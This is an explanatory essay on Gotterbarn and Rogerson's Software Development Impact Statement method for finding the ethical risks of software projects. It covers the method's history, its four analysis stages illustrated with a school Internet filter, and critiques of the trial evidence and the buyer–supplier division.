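# Software Development Impact Statements (SoDIS): Gotterbarn and Rogerson's method for finding the ethical risks of software projects

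## What a Software Development Impact Statement is and why it was devised

A Software Development Impact Statement (SoDIS) is a written analysis of how each task in a software project might harm each person or group it affects, with changes to the plan that would prevent the harm. The name also refers to the process of producing this document. Don Gotterbarn and Simon Rogerson, two computer ethics academics, devised the method in the late 1990s and then built a Windows program to support it. Gotterbarn, of East Tennessee State University, was the lead author of the Software Engineering Code of Ethics, on which Rogerson also worked. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), Rogerson spent eleven years in industry as a programmer, systems analyst and manager before going into teaching, and ran the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester from 1995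 to 2010.

Computing for Sustainability's *computing ethics meet computing sustainability* (2007) recounts a lunch at which Gotterbarn talked about a button that starts a car's engine while the owner is still walking towards it. The programming is easy, and a developer could model, code and test it in good conscience. But most cars outside the United States had manual gearboxes, and a manual car left in gear moves when its engine starts. It could run over someone standing in front of it, and the specification doesn't mention that person.

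### Ordinary risk analysis and what it leaves out

Software teams in the 1990s already analysed risk. In the usual procedure, the team lists what could go wrong, estimates a probability and a loss for each item, and ranks the items by multiplying the two. A one-in-five chance of a ten-week delay counts as two weeks of expected delay, so it ranks above a one-in-ten chance of a five-week delay, which counts as half a week. The team then picks a cut-off and deals with the risks above it. Gotterbarn's *Reducing Software Failures* (2002) compares this to a pilot's pre-flight checklist, except that developers choose to ignore some of the items.

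The losses in this sum are intra-project risks, meaning risks to the project itself: late delivery, overspending and missing functions. An extra-project risk is a risk to someone outside the development team and the customer, such as a patient whose treatment depends on the software. It is counted in the sum only if it could lead to a lawsuit or a lost sale.

Gotterbarn and Rogerson argue that software can arrive on time, within budget and with every function the customer asked for, and still fail.

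Gotterbarn is making two claims here. First, he openly sets out to correct the meaning of "failure" so that it includes serious harm to other people. This is a moral position and needs no data. Second, he makes the causal claim that such failures happen because developers consider too few stakeholders (people or groups whom the project significantly affects) and too few kinds of risk.

Gotterbarn offers thin evidence that narrow consultation led to later harm. He cites a 1993 book by Farbey, Land and Targett, who studied projects in 16 organisations and found that, vendors aside, everyone involved in evaluating an IT investment came from inside the organisation. This is good evidence that firms consulted narrowly, but it doesn't show that doing so caused harm. He also says that many companies went out of business by caring only about short-term efficiency, but names none of them. Gotterbarn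 and Rogerson (2005), in *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development*, treat the successes of SoDIS as strong evidence that narrow project objectives are a root cause of IT failures. That inference depends on how good the trials were.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

Gotterbarn's argument relies heavily on his main example. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. Gotterbarn writes that Aegis met every requirement of the developer and the customer, but that its designers ignored its users and the conditions they would work in. He adds that its interface was "a primary factor" in the deaths of 263 people.

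The figure of 263 deaths is wrong; the accepted toll is 290 (274 passengers and 16 crew). Gotterbarn's earlier conference abstract of the same title also gives 263, so the error is not a misprint in one version. The 2002 paper does not cite any report on the shooting.

The claim about the interface is partly right. The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, while sailors in the ship's combat centre reported one descending towards them. Fogarty blamed the error largely on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack, which affected how they read the data. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that conclusion but asked for further work on the displays, because the captain and his assistants had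 to shift their attention between screens to gather vital information. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, pointed out that the American warships in the area lacked equipment to listen to civil air traffic control.

"A contributing factor" would therefore be fair, but "a primary factor" goes further than the official inquiries did. The missing radio equipment arguably supports Gotterbarn's argument better than the interface does, although he doesn't mention it. Someone who had listed airline passengers as stakeholders of a warship in a busy air corridor might well have asked how the crew would hear the pilots' radio conversations.

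### What Gotterbarn and Rogerson add

Gotterbarn and Rogerson present SoDIS as extending risk analysis in three ways. It covers risks beyond schedule, budget and function, allows qualitative judgements as well as quantities, and includes stakeholders beyond the developer and the customer, to whom a typical analysis is usually limited.

The extensions depend on one another. Once the analyst asks about social and ethical harm, there are more people to consider, and many of the harms to them have no agreed unit of measurement. Gotterbarn counts overt injury as a negative effect, as when medical software gives out a lethal dose, but he also counts the loss or reduction of something good, as when software restricts people's freedom of expression. Nobody has a sensible figure for such losses, so a method that ranks risks by multiplying numbers will tend to leave them out. SoDIS instead has the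 analyst answer structured questions about each task and stakeholder, which the next section describes. The drawback is that the analyst must judge which concerns matter most without even a rough number to check against.

Gotterbarn's list of stakeholders includes users and their families, communities, social institutions, the natural environment, and the developers themselves. He justifies this breadth by citing engineers' duty to protect public health, safety and welfare, which is common in professional codes. He also recognizes that the list could grow without end. He asks for a balance between including people who are ethically remote from the project and leaving out most of those who matter, but gives no rule for where to stop.

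Some software engineers had already distinguished direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect ones, who have an interest in it without using it. Gotterbarn objects that in practice the second group still consisted of people with a business connection to the customer. As an example of who this leaves out, he cites 47 people killed by falling debris from a Patriot missile, but he gives no source for this figure either.

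### The argument with Boehm

Gotterbarn develops his position mostly against that of Barry Boehm, the American software engineer whose "spiral" model was one of the few development methods to include risk analysis. A team that follows this model produces software in a series of releases and reviews the risks again on each turn of the spiral. Gotterbarn approves of the repetition but objects that the risks reviewed are the familiar intra-project ones.

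Boehm's later Win-Win model comes closer to what Gotterbarn wants. At each phase the analyst identifies the stakeholders, works out what each needs to call the project a success (their "win conditions"), and negotiates these into a set everybody can accept. Gotterbarn grants that this goes further towards a proper list of stakeholders than any rival method. He even likens it to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's procedure of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. But he also makes three criticisms of the model.

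The first criticism concerns who counts as a stakeholder. Gotterbarn quotes a definition of a stakeholder as "anyone that has a direct business interest in the system or product" and who stands to gain or lose by the outcome. He argues that this would exclude both the sailors on the Vincennes and the passengers on the airliner. This seems inconsistent with a slightly earlier passage in the same paper, which uses the same sailors to show how Win-Win would bring in new stakeholders. The sailors would want to tell clearly whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, and the negotiators would add that to the plan. The passengers are a stronger example because they have no "business interest" in the system on any reading of the term. The quoted wording also closely resembles a definition in Roger Pressman's software engineering textbook, so the criticism may apply more to the textbook version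 of the model than to Boehm's.

He also objects to the bargaining. A negotiation is fair only if the parties know what they need and can express it about equally well, and a software project's stakeholders can't. A naval procurement office can write down its win conditions in detail, while a passenger doesn't know that the negotiation is taking place.

The most serious criticism of Win-Win is that it gives every requirement the same standing and leaves all of them open to negotiation. Gotterbarn thinks some requirements should be ruled out because they are wrong, and others are morally compulsory. If so, better representation would not repair the model, because even a fair bargain could trade away something that nobody had the right to trade.

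Gotterbarn's remedy is to add SoDIS analyses to Boehm's model, which marks a project's progress with three "anchor points", milestones at which the team has the technical information to decide whether and how to go on: life cycle objectives, life cycle architecture, and initial operational capability. He proposes one analysis at the start of the project and another as a fourth anchor point. This deals with the first criticism directly but the second only partly, because an analyst considers the weaker parties' interests for them and they still don't get a voice.

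### Where the idea came from

The remote ancestor of the SoDIS is the environmental impact statement. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became US law on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to prepare a statement on any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Congress wanted the statement to force officials to take the Act's goals seriously while they were still deciding. Social harm was secondary. As *Guidelines and Principles for Social Impact Assessment* points out, the federal regulations provide that economic or social effects alone do not require a statement.

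Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, applied the idea to software. ComputingCases.org's *A History of Social Impact Analysis* traces this to a 1990 address in which he proposed that designers investigate a system's social impact early enough to change the system. Gotterbarn writes in *An Ethical Decision Support Tool*, an undated account of the origins of SoDIS, that Shneiderman wanted to involve the public in designing technology, and that Huff and Jawer narrowed the idea in 1994 to participatory design, in which future users help to design the software. Gotterbarn and Rogerson come next in that account.

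Their founding paper, *The Ethics of Software Project Management*, is dated both 1997 and 1998 in the literature, sometimes within a single article. Gotterbarn's 2002 paper, for example, has 1997 in the text and 1998 in the references. Both dates are correct. Rogerson lists the work as a talk at a 1997 conference at Linköping University in Sweden and as a chapter in a book edited by Göran Collste, *Ethics and information technology*, published in Delhi in 1998. The library record for that book confirms that it collects papers from a 1997 conference.

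The US National Science Foundation then funded the work under grant 9874684. Rogerson lists this as an SGER award, the foundation's label for small exploratory grants, and also lists support from the American software industry. According to the project abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the project aimed to refine the concepts for spotting ethical risks, begin work on ways to resolve them, build a prototype, connect it to the project management tools that industry already used, and prepare the process for adoption into national and international standards.

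The main publications came between 2001 and 2005. Gotterbarn gave *Reducing Software Failures* at a conference in Gdańsk, which Szejko and Ryba date to June 2001 in *Extending the SoDIS Process*. That November he presented *Enhancing Risk Analysis Using Software Development Impact Statements* (2001) at a NASA software engineering workshop. The journal version of the Gdańsk paper followed in 2002, although, according to a note on the journal's page for it, the editors believe it was submitted to them first. Another conference paper, *Addressing Ethical and Professional Risks of ICT Development* (2002), names the same two causes of failure. These papers make largely the same argument, so citations to them don't count as citations to separate work. The joint article of 2005 restates the argument and adds reports of trials.

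Gotterbarn and Rogerson kept the central idea of the environmental impact statement, that people should predict harm in writing before they act and name the measures that would reduce it. Gotterbarn also kept the view that what people discover while preparing the statement matters more than the finished document.

A SoDIS differs most from an environmental impact statement in what it covers and when it is done. An environmental statement typically covers a whole proposal, such as a dam or a road, in one early pass. In a SoDIS, the analyst examines a project's individual tasks, and does so again at each stage: when the team decides whether to start, when it settles the requirements, and when it has a detailed plan. This suits software because a decision within one task, such as which testers to recruit or what an alarm should display, can do damage that a description of the whole project would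 not reveal. Gotterbarn also admired this repetition in Boehm's work.

Shneiderman wanted the public involved, and the classroom exercise that grew out of his proposal has students interview people and watch them use a system. The basic SoDIS procedure, as Gotterbarn describes it, has the developer identify the stakeholders and consider how each task affects them, but none of its four steps requires the developer to consult them.

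## How to carry out a SoDIS analysis

A SoDIS analysis has four stages. The analyst identifies the stakeholders, lists the project's tasks, asks a fixed set of questions about how each task might harm each stakeholder, and records every concern, with a remedy if there is one. One person could do this on paper, but the SoDIS Project Auditor, Gotterbarn and Rogerson's Windows program, automates most of the clerical work. *A Practical Mechanism for Ethical Risk Assessment* (Gotterbarn, Clear and Kwan, 2009) describes a later group form, the SoDIS inspection, in which a team first establishes the project's context and then runs the detailed audit.

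Gotterbarn and Rogerson use the example of a school Internet filter, software that stops pupils from opening unsuitable websites. It is a good example because it looks harmless. The tasks, answers and figures below are illustrative additions to their example.

### Stage 1: find the stakeholders

In the Project Auditor, the analyst chooses a project type and gets a standard list of stakeholder roles for it. The list for a business project includes stockholders, for example, but Gotterbarn notes that the list for a military project doesn't. The same screen shows the project's statement of work, so the analyst can reread what the project is for while thinking about whom it affects.

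The standard list is only a start. The analyst adds to it by asking:

- Whose behaviour, daily routine or way of working will the project change?
- Whose circumstances, job, livelihood or community will it change?
- Whose experiences will it change?

These questions apply to the development of the software as well as its delivery, so the analysis includes anyone the project harms only while the team is building or testing the product.

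Suppose one teacher asks for the filter. At first the list includes only that teacher and the developer. The question about ways of working adds the other teachers, who use the same connection and may find during a lesson that a page they planned to show won't open. It also adds the network administrator, who will have to keep the filter up to date and deal with complaints. The pupils belong on the list because their experience of the Internet at school will change. The question about livelihoods adds the owners of blocked sites, who may lose readers or income. They are the easiest to miss, since they have no dealings with the school and will probably never learn that it has a filter.

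Gotterbarn also counts as a stakeholder anyone to whom the developer owes an obligation, and he suggests searching the professional codes of ethics for such obligations. The analyst starts with a duty, such as respect for privacy, and looks for people towards whom the team could breach it. If the filter logs the pages that pupils try to open, the analyst would identify the pupils as stakeholders, and then their parents.

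The analyst still has to decide where the list should stop. If it includes only the teacher and the developer, the analysis will show little beyond whether the filter works. But the filter also affects the companies that advertise on blocked sites, those companies' shareholders, and others less directly connected to it. Each added group means more work in stage 3, and an analyst who has to answer the questions for fifty groups will start answering carelessly.

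A workable test is to keep anyone for whom the analyst can name a specific and significant harm. The analyst would then leave out an advertiser that loses a few hundred schoolchildren's page views, but keep a small charity that gives medical advice to teenagers, because those schoolchildren are its audience. "Owners of blocked sites" may therefore be too broad a group, since it puts the charity together with a gambling company. In any case, Gotterbarn wants the list to include at least the software's users, related cultural groups and society.

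### Stage 2: list the tasks

What counts as a task depends on the project's stage. The Project Auditor has a separate analysis for each of three phases, because Gotterbarn holds that each phase has its own risks.

| Phase | What serves as a task | Illustration from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An action that the team must take before the project can start | Agree who at the school decides what is unsuitable |
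| Requirements | Something the software must do | Block any page that contains a word on a list |
| Detailed plan | A scheduled piece of work | Compile the list of blocked words |

A page of a design can also serve as a task. For the detailed analysis, the analyst works from a preliminary Gantt chart, a bar chart of tasks against dates, and can import the tasks from the project plan.

Project managers call each item in such a plan a work breakdown package. It normally records details such as the dates, the cost and the conditions for completion, and SoDIS adds an entry for its own analysis. Gotterbarn shows this with a sample project for launching a product called Cyclone, in which one task is to list 20 organisations to test an early version. The plan says that the customer must approve the testers in writing. Under ordinary risk analysis, it says that the product is a new concept and that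 the team has few contacts in the area, so the developer may not find enough suitable testers. The SoDIS entry below is marked "Not Started". That analysis would also cover what might happen to the testers, such as whether an unfinished program could destroy their files.

Some harms show up only at one phase. The decision to block pages by word is part of the requirements, and the team may have built everything else around it by the time there is a detailed plan. But a plan to try the filter on one class in the week before its exams won't appear in any list of requirements. Gotterbarn argues that finding such problems early saves the developer time and money. This is plausible, but he gives no figures.

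### Stage 3: put each task and stakeholder through the questions

The analyst now takes one task and one stakeholder at a time and answers a series of questions that all begin "Might this task...?" The program fills in the name of the task. For the filter, one question would be whether "Compile the list of blocked words" might discriminate against the pupils.

The questions come from ten basic moral rules that the American philosopher Bernard Gert set out in *Morality* (1988). Five forbid harming people directly by killing, hurting or disabling them, or by taking away their freedom or pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep promises, obey the law and do their duty. Gotterbarn and Rogerson took these rules to imply rights, such as those to liberty, physical security, free speech and property. A developer who breaks a rule therefore wrongs a particular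 person, so the analyst has to ask about each stakeholder separately.

Most of Gert's rules tell people what not to do. A software professional also has positive duties, and Gotterbarn took these from the codes of ethics of several computing bodies. The codes overlap a great deal, so he reduced their demands to five general principles. He then combined Gert's rules with the demands of the codes and framed the result as 32 questions. Some of those visible on the program's screen concern whether the task might:

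- cause loss of information or property, or environmental damage that affects the stakeholder
- modify or destroy files that the stakeholder owns or uses
- make the stakeholder spend resources unnecessarily
- lead to software that lowers the stakeholder's quality of life
- overlook the stakeholder's needs
- discriminate against the stakeholder.

The question about needs is an example of what the codes contributed, since it has no obvious counterpart among Gert's rules, unless it comes under doing one's duty. Gotterbarn's 2002 paper doesn't name the five principles or print all 32 questions, so anyone using it without the program would have to write the missing questions themselves. They could check their draft against the list in the grant abstract on Grantome: privacy, access, security, autonomy, safety and harmfulness. At least the first two are concerns for the school filter. Analysts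 using the program can also add questions if the standard ones don't fit a project.

The method had a simpler form before the program existed, and it is still the quickest way to see how the analysis works. The analyst draws up a table for each moral rule, with a row for every major requirement and a column for every stakeholder, and writes Y in a cell if meeting that requirement might break the rule for that stakeholder. Gotterbarn gives this example for the rule "Don't cause harm":

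| | Customer | Developer | User | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement 1 | N | N | N | N |
| Requirement 2 | N | N | N | Y |
| Requirement 3 | Y | N | Y | Y |

Requirement 3 might harm the customer, so even a team that considered only the customer would find the problem. Requirement 2 might harm only the community, so a team that considered only the customer, the developer and the user would answer no for all three and pass it as safe.

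Gotterbarn doesn't say what the three requirements are. For the filter, requirement 2 could be that the software sends the address of every page it blocks to a list shared with other schools. This doesn't harm the teacher who asked for the filter, the developer, or the school's own pupils, for whom the page is already blocked. But if the filter has blocked the medical charity's page by mistake, every school that uses the list will now block it too.

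A Y means only that harm is possible, however likely or severe, so the three Ys against requirement 3 don't make it worse than requirement 2. Gotterbarn also uses the table to look for stakeholders the analyst missed in stage 1. The "Community" column is the obvious place to start, because a Y there ought to make the analyst ask who exactly would suffer. Once the analyst identifies the charity, he or she adds a column for it and goes through the requirements again.

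### Stage 4: record the concern and change the plan

When the analyst answers yes to a question in the program, a form opens for recording the concern. The analyst describes the problem, rates its severity as critical, significant or minor, and enters a remedy if one is known. The rating is based on the worst harm the task could lead to, even if a milder one is more likely. Gotterbarn regards this assessment as the most important part of the process. If the problem is serious enough, the analyst has to decide whether to change the task, delete it, or add another task to prevent the harm.

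In the version Gotterbarn shows, the analyst can also mark a concern as urgent or confidential, and save it without a remedy. The form includes a warning that nobody can edit a concern after adding it. This means typing mistakes can't be corrected, but it also prevents a manager from quietly toning down a concern.

Gotterbarn's own example comes from the Cyclone project. The task is drawing up the list of testers, and the stakeholder is "The Audience Today", apparently the people watching him demonstrate the program. The concern is that they will have wasted their time if testing isn't finished before the presentation. The example shows which boxes to fill in, but not what a serious concern looks like. A complete entry for the school filter might read as follows.

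| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compile the list of blocked words | Illustrative |
| Stakeholder | Pupils | Gotterbarn and Rogerson's example |
| Question | Might this task fail to take into consideration the needs of the stakeholder? | Project Auditor |
| Concern | The list will contain sexual terms. Pages about puberty, contraception and sexual abuse use the same terms, so the filter will block those as well. A pupil who is being abused may be unable to reach a site that offers help. | Illustrative |
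| Severity | Critical | SoDIS scale, illustrative rating |
| Remedy: change the task | Before approving the list, the school nurse tests it against a set of health and child protection sites and makes sure that all of them open. | Illustrative |
| Remedy: add a task | Build a button on the "page blocked" screen that lets a pupil ask for a review without giving a name. | Illustrative |

The concern is critical under the worst-case rule because a pupil who needs help could be unable to find it. Most pupils who run into this problem will only have trouble with their biology homework, which alone would make the concern minor or perhaps significant.

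The entry also describes the harm precisely enough for somebody to act on it. "The filter may restrict access to information" would be true, but nobody could tell from it what to change or when the problem was solved. The analyst has rejected a third option, deleting the task and blocking a list of particular sites instead of words. That would remove this concern completely, but it would also let through unsuitable sites that nobody has listed yet. The analyst and the school have to decide which remedy is better, because answering the SoDIS questions doesn't determine that.

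Both remedies require the analyst to return to earlier stages. The review button is a new task, which could itself do harm. It gives the network administrator more work, and a request to unblock a page about abuse could identify the pupil who made it, even without a name, if the administrator can see which computer it came from. The changed task gives the nurse a job, which makes the nurse a stakeholder, so the analyst should go through the questions for the nurse on every other task too. Gotterbarn designed the program so that an analyst who thinks of another stakeholder halfway through can switch to the stakeholder screen, add the name, and return to an analysis that now includes it.

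The team then needs to add the remedies to the project plan and assign dates and people to them, as it does for other tasks. If the remedies stay in the SoDIS file, the team will have documented a foreseen harm without acting to prevent it.

### What the Project Auditor does and how much work it leaves

*Using SoDIS as a Risk Analysis Process* (Gotterbarn and Clear, 2004) describes the Project Auditor to computing teachers as a CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tool, a program that helps people develop software. Szejko and Ryba, who built a separate version for buyers and suppliers, call it a decision support tool. The second name is more informative because the program only supports decisions that people make.

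The program supplies the standard stakeholder roles, pairs every task with every stakeholder, displays the questions, stores the answers and concerns, and produces statistical reports on the main ethical issues in the project. This helps because people who work through hundreds of combinations by hand will skip some. The analyst still has to think of the stakeholders who aren't on the standard list, imagine how a task could hurt them, judge how bad that would be and find a remedy. If nobody enters the owners of blocked sites as stakeholders, for example, the program will never display a question about them, and the finished analysis will still look complete.

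The number of answers is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of stakeholders and the number of questions. As an illustration, take a plan for the filter with 10 tasks and 8 stakeholders: the teacher who asked for it, the other teachers, the pupils, their parents, the head teacher, the network administrator, the owners of blocked sites and the developer. With all 32 questions, the analyst has to give

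10 × 8 × 32 = 2,560 answers.

Giving all 2,560 answers at ten seconds each would take about seven hours, not counting the time to write up concerns. Adding the school nurse as a ninth stakeholder would require another 10 × 32 = 320 answers. An eleventh task would add 256 to the original total, and a question of the analyst's own would add 80. The number of answers for this project could be somewhat lower, because Gotterbarn describes some of the questions as being about a software professional's general responsibility, and an analyst might need to answer those only once per task. But this is a small project, and a real plan may well have hundreds of tasks.

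The program has a "No for all stakeholders" button, which lets the analyst answer no to a question about a task once for everybody on the list. Using it every time would reduce the 2,560 answers to 320 clicks. More realistically, suppose that for each task 24 of the 32 questions get a single no and the other 8 get a separate answer for each of the eight stakeholders. That makes 24 + 64 = 88 clicks per task, or 880 for all ten tasks, about a third of the full number.

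This is sensible for some questions. Booking a room for the teachers' training session won't destroy anyone's files, so the analyst doesn't need to confirm this eight times. But the analyst has to be sure that the answer is no for everyone, and the people most likely to come to mind are those ordinary risk analysis already covers. In Gotterbarn's table, requirement 2 might harm the community but not the customer, the developer or the user. An analyst who was getting tired and had thought about only the other three might well press the button, and would then record a no for the community too.

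It is safer to use the button only when the task could not cause that kind of harm to anyone, and to answer separately for each stakeholder when the answer could differ between them. It also helps to start with the stakeholders furthest from the project, such as the owners of blocked sites, so that the analyst considers them before being tempted to use the button.

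## How to judge a SoDIS analysis: trials, weaknesses and proposed repairs

### The reported trials

By 2005, according to Gotterbarn and Rogerson, teams had applied SoDIS in different domains on several continents. The published record only weakly supports their claim that narrow objectives are a root cause of project failure. In his 2002 paper, Gotterbarn reports in a single sentence that tests in the UK and the USA helped people identify project risks early. He doesn't name the projects, count the risks, or compare them with what the teams would have found without SoDIS.

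The most striking result comes from a blind test in which, according to the method's supporters, a SoDIS analysis found risks worth $250,000. The significance of that figure depends on the size of the project, since it would be huge for a $300,000 project but trivial for a large defence contract. It also matters who calculated it, because analysts who estimate the value of their own findings have a reason to overestimate. "Worth" could mean the full loss if the risks came true, or the expected loss, which would be much smaller.

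The test also needs a comparison group, because another team with the same documents and the same amount of time, but only an ordinary checklist, might have found just as much.

Even if the figure is right, it barely supports the claim about root causes. A risk priced in dollars is most likely a risk to the project or the company paying for it. A saving of $250,000 would be a good reason for a company to buy the program, but it wouldn't show that projects fail because developers ignore outsiders.

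In another trial, novices used SoDIS on the documents of old projects and foresaw the failures that had happened. This is a sensible design because nobody has to wait years for the outcome. It also comes closer to testing the causal claim. If beginners could see the trouble in the plan, perhaps the original team had the skill to see it too but was looking in the wrong place.

But hindsight can easily bias such a trial. Whoever chooses the projects knows how they ended and may pick ones whose documents make the trouble obvious. The people marking the answers may also accept "users could be unhappy" as a prediction of a specific disaster. Independent evaluators who didn't know how each project had ended would largely solve the marking problem.

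False alarms are harder to deal with. With so many questions to answer, a novice could record a hundred concerns, and a few of those will come true by luck. Suppose that 20 out of 100 projects fail in a certain way, and that novices warn of this failure in 90% of the projects that suffer it but also in 70% of those that don't. They would give 18 correct warnings and 56 false ones, so a warning would raise the probability of failure from 20% to only about 24%. A trial that used only failed projects would show the 90% but not the 56 false alarms. The novices would need to read the documents of successful projects as well, without knowing which projects had failed.

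Supporters also point to groups in Australia, New Zealand, Poland and the UK. Their work suggests that people other than the inventors could use the method, but it provides little evidence about whether the method finds the right risks. The Polish work that Szejko and Ryba published redesigns the process in response to doubts about the original, so it hardly counts as another success.

Much of the New Zealand work took place within SoDIS SEPIA, the Software Engineering Practice Improvement Alliance, which began in 2001. In *SoDIS SEPIA*, Clear, McHaney and Gotterbarn (2004) describe their efforts to build a network of researchers in colleges and companies in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. They admit that starting a research programme from nothing is difficult, and they review failures as well as successes. The failures were in building partnerships, so they don't show how often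 SoDIS misses a serious harm or raises a pointless concern.

Gotterbarn and Clear write that SEPIA also aimed to "promulgate" the use of SoDIS in industry and education. Researchers often promote methods they invented, and there is nothing improper about that, but it makes independent evaluation more important.

### The electronic voting study

The best publicly documented project linked with SoDIS is a British study of electronic voting, which the government commissioned from Rogerson's university, De Montfort. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament, the study cost £84,910 and examined the practical requirements for remote voting.

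BBC News' *Text message votes 'trivialises' elections* (2002) describes research led by Lawrence Pratchett. Many people surveyed thought it a good idea to vote by telephone, Internet or digital television but said they wouldn't do so themselves. Many worried about security and privacy, and some had trouble entering identification numbers accurately. The researchers expected little effect on turnout and advised against large-scale remote voting until the government had dealt with secrecy, security and public confidence.

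This is useful advice, but it is hard to tell what SoDIS contributed to it. Neither the minister's description in Hansard nor the BBC report mentions the method, and the findings about voters came from the survey and focus groups. The chapter *Balancing security and simplicity in e-voting* (Pratchett, Wingfield and colleagues, 2005), which Rogerson co-wrote, treats the conflict between security and convenience as a fundamental problem. A SoDIS analysis could have exposed that conflict. A task such as "give every voter a long identification number" protects voters from fraud but shuts out some who can't type it correctly. Showing that SoDIS actually exposed the conflict would require a record of the analysis, including any concerns it added to those from the survey.

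Later events lend some support to the researchers' caution. The Electoral Commission, which has to evaluate every electoral pilot scheme in England and Wales, concluded that the 2007 electronic voting pilots had taken needlessly high risks after too little testing. Somebody had looked beyond budget and schedule and warned the government about security five years earlier, but it still ran into the problem. This doesn't fit the root-cause claim very well.

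### Guessing what absent people want

Gotterbarn and Rogerson concede that developers may have to guess what absent stakeholders want, and they rely on group analysis to improve the guesses. A group should do better than one person, because a tester may think of a problem that a programmer would miss, and colleagues can challenge a careless "no".

But five developers may share the same wrong idea. In the voting study, Pratchett told the BBC, many older people in the focus groups said they wouldn't use electronic voting but "couldn't see why others shouldn't use it." A developer might well assume that these people would object to the whole scheme, and discussion with other developers would not reliably correct that mistake.

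The obvious repair is to ask some of the stakeholders, as analysts are expected to do in several present-day impact assessments. Interviewing every group on a long list would take too long, so a team could reasonably limit its interviews to concerns it has rated critical and questions on which the analysts disagree. It should also mark which answers came from stakeholders and which were guesses, so that later readers can tell how far to trust them.

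### Harm from several tasks together

Analysts answer the questions for one task at a time, but tasks that are harmless alone can do harm together. In an online voting system, for example, one task might be to record when each voter logs in, so that nobody votes twice. Another might be to store each vote with the time it arrived, so that auditors can investigate faults. Neither record alone reveals how anyone voted, but anybody who obtains both can match the times and work out who voted for whom.

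SoDIS relies on the analyst's familiarity with the project to find such risks. An experienced analyst might remember the login record when reaching the task about storing votes, but the program won't prompt for it. Asking the questions about every pair of tasks is also impractical. Even the small school filter project, with 10 tasks, has 45 pairs. With 8 stakeholders and 32 questions, that means 45 × 8 × 32 = 11,520 more answers, which would still not cover harm that takes three tasks to produce.

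It takes less work to group the tasks that handle the same data or affect the same vulnerable people, and ask the questions once about each group. In the voting example, all the tasks that store information about a voter would go into one group, and analysts would then have a fair chance of noticing the problem when they asked about privacy. Somebody still has to choose the groups well. This matters more when several people divide the analysis, because the person who examines the login record may never see the task about storing votes.

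### Who should look for the harm, and who should pay

A more basic objection concerns money. Szejko points out in *Incorporating Ethics into the Software Process* (2002) that a software project consists of two projects. The buyer works out what it needs, checks what it receives and decides whether to accept it, while the supplier plans and builds the software. They cooperate, but each has its own goals, shareholders, employees and surroundings.

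Szejko asks why a supplier's project manager should worry about the buyer's stakeholders if the contract doesn't mention their needs, and who would pay for the work. Spending the supplier's money on it might be unfair to the supplier's shareholders and staff. He also doubts that a supplier can be responsible for every future use of its software, intended or not. The buyer, in turn, has trouble considering the supplier's stakeholders, because it may know nothing about the supplier's employees or technology and may draw up its plan before choosing a supplier.

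Szejko proposes dividing the analysis between the buyer and the supplier. The buyer examines the harm to its stakeholders, then adds requirements to the specification and tasks to its plan. For example, if an outside company writes a feasibility report and stands to gain from its conclusions, the buyer adds a task for somebody independent to evaluate them. The supplier examines the harm to its own stakeholders and adjusts how it develops the software. The two sides also agree on checkpoints where their processes meet. Szejko wonders whether companies should also have "Software Ethics Assurance teams", like the independent groups that check software quality.

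Szejko and Ryba turned the idea into a prototype Windows program called SSIA (Software Support for Impact Analysis). It divides a project into planning, negotiation, development and deployment. The analyst enters stakeholders separately for the buyer and the supplier, gives them roles such as end-user or designer, and links them to particular phases. The SoDIS analysis then runs separately for each side and produces new or changed tasks. The program can exchange project schedules with other software. Szejko and Ryba acknowledge that it doesn't connect the resulting tasks to a timeline, so someone has to decide when each remedy should happen. They compared their results with those of the original SoDIS on one example project. A single example from the program's designers can illustrate the process, but it can't show that the process works better in general.

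The division does resolve the question of payment. Suppose the school that wants an Internet filter decides that pupils must be able to reach child protection sites. It puts this requirement in the specification and the supplier includes the work in the price, so nobody expects the supplier to do it for free.

But it also separates the people who know about a harm from the people who have to look for it. The filter's supplier may have sold the same product to fifty schools and know that it blocks medical pages. The school is buying its first filter and doesn't know this, yet under a strict division it would have to find out for itself. Gotterbarn has a strong reply, because the Software Engineering Code of Ethics requires engineers to act in the public interest, and an engineer can't escape that duty by pointing to the contract. Warning the school costs little, but redesigning the filter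 is expensive, and the code doesn't settle who should pay for it.

Separate analyses also depend on the supplier being open. Computerwoche's *No trade secrets if electronic voting to succeed* reports a talk in Wellington in which Gotterbarn described checking an electronic voting system in Pittsburgh. The organizers assured him that their audit procedures were adequate but wouldn't describe them, because they were confidential. They also couldn't prove that the machines would start with no votes in their memories. A buyer in that position can't answer the SoDIS questions properly. The contract would have to require the supplier to disclose what the buyer's analysts need. This requirement is probably the most useful checkpoint to add to Szejko's scheme.

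Szejko's scheme also has a gap for harm to people with no connection to the supplier or the buyer. The medical charity whose page the filter blocks is not the supplier's customer and has no dealings with the school. Szejko would presumably leave this harm to the buyer, since he treats harm to society as arising on the buyer's side. That works only if the buyer cares about the harm, and sometimes the buyer benefits from it.

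### The Māori software project

To his credit, Gotterbarn examined what happens when his own method is used on a project whose stakeholders don't share the values behind the SoDIS questions. In *Developing Software in Bicultural Context* (2006), he reviews a SoDIS analysis of software for Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand. He explores the tensions between the two cultures, asks how far a Māori worldview is compatible with the values embedded in SoDIS, and draws lessons about avoiding colonization in such a project.

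Suppose, for example, that a man has typed up his family's whakapapa, or genealogy, and agrees to let a family history website publish it. He owns the file and has given permission, so the analyst answers no to every question about him. But many Māori regard whakapapa as belonging to the whole kin group, and some of it as sacred, so his relatives may say he had no right to agree.

The Project Auditor lets the analyst add the kin group as a stakeholder and write a new question about who may give permission. This helps if the analyst knows enough to do it. But the analyst would still decide whether publication counts as harm and how severe it is, which may be what the kin group objects to. A fuller repair would let the group decide whether the task goes ahead.

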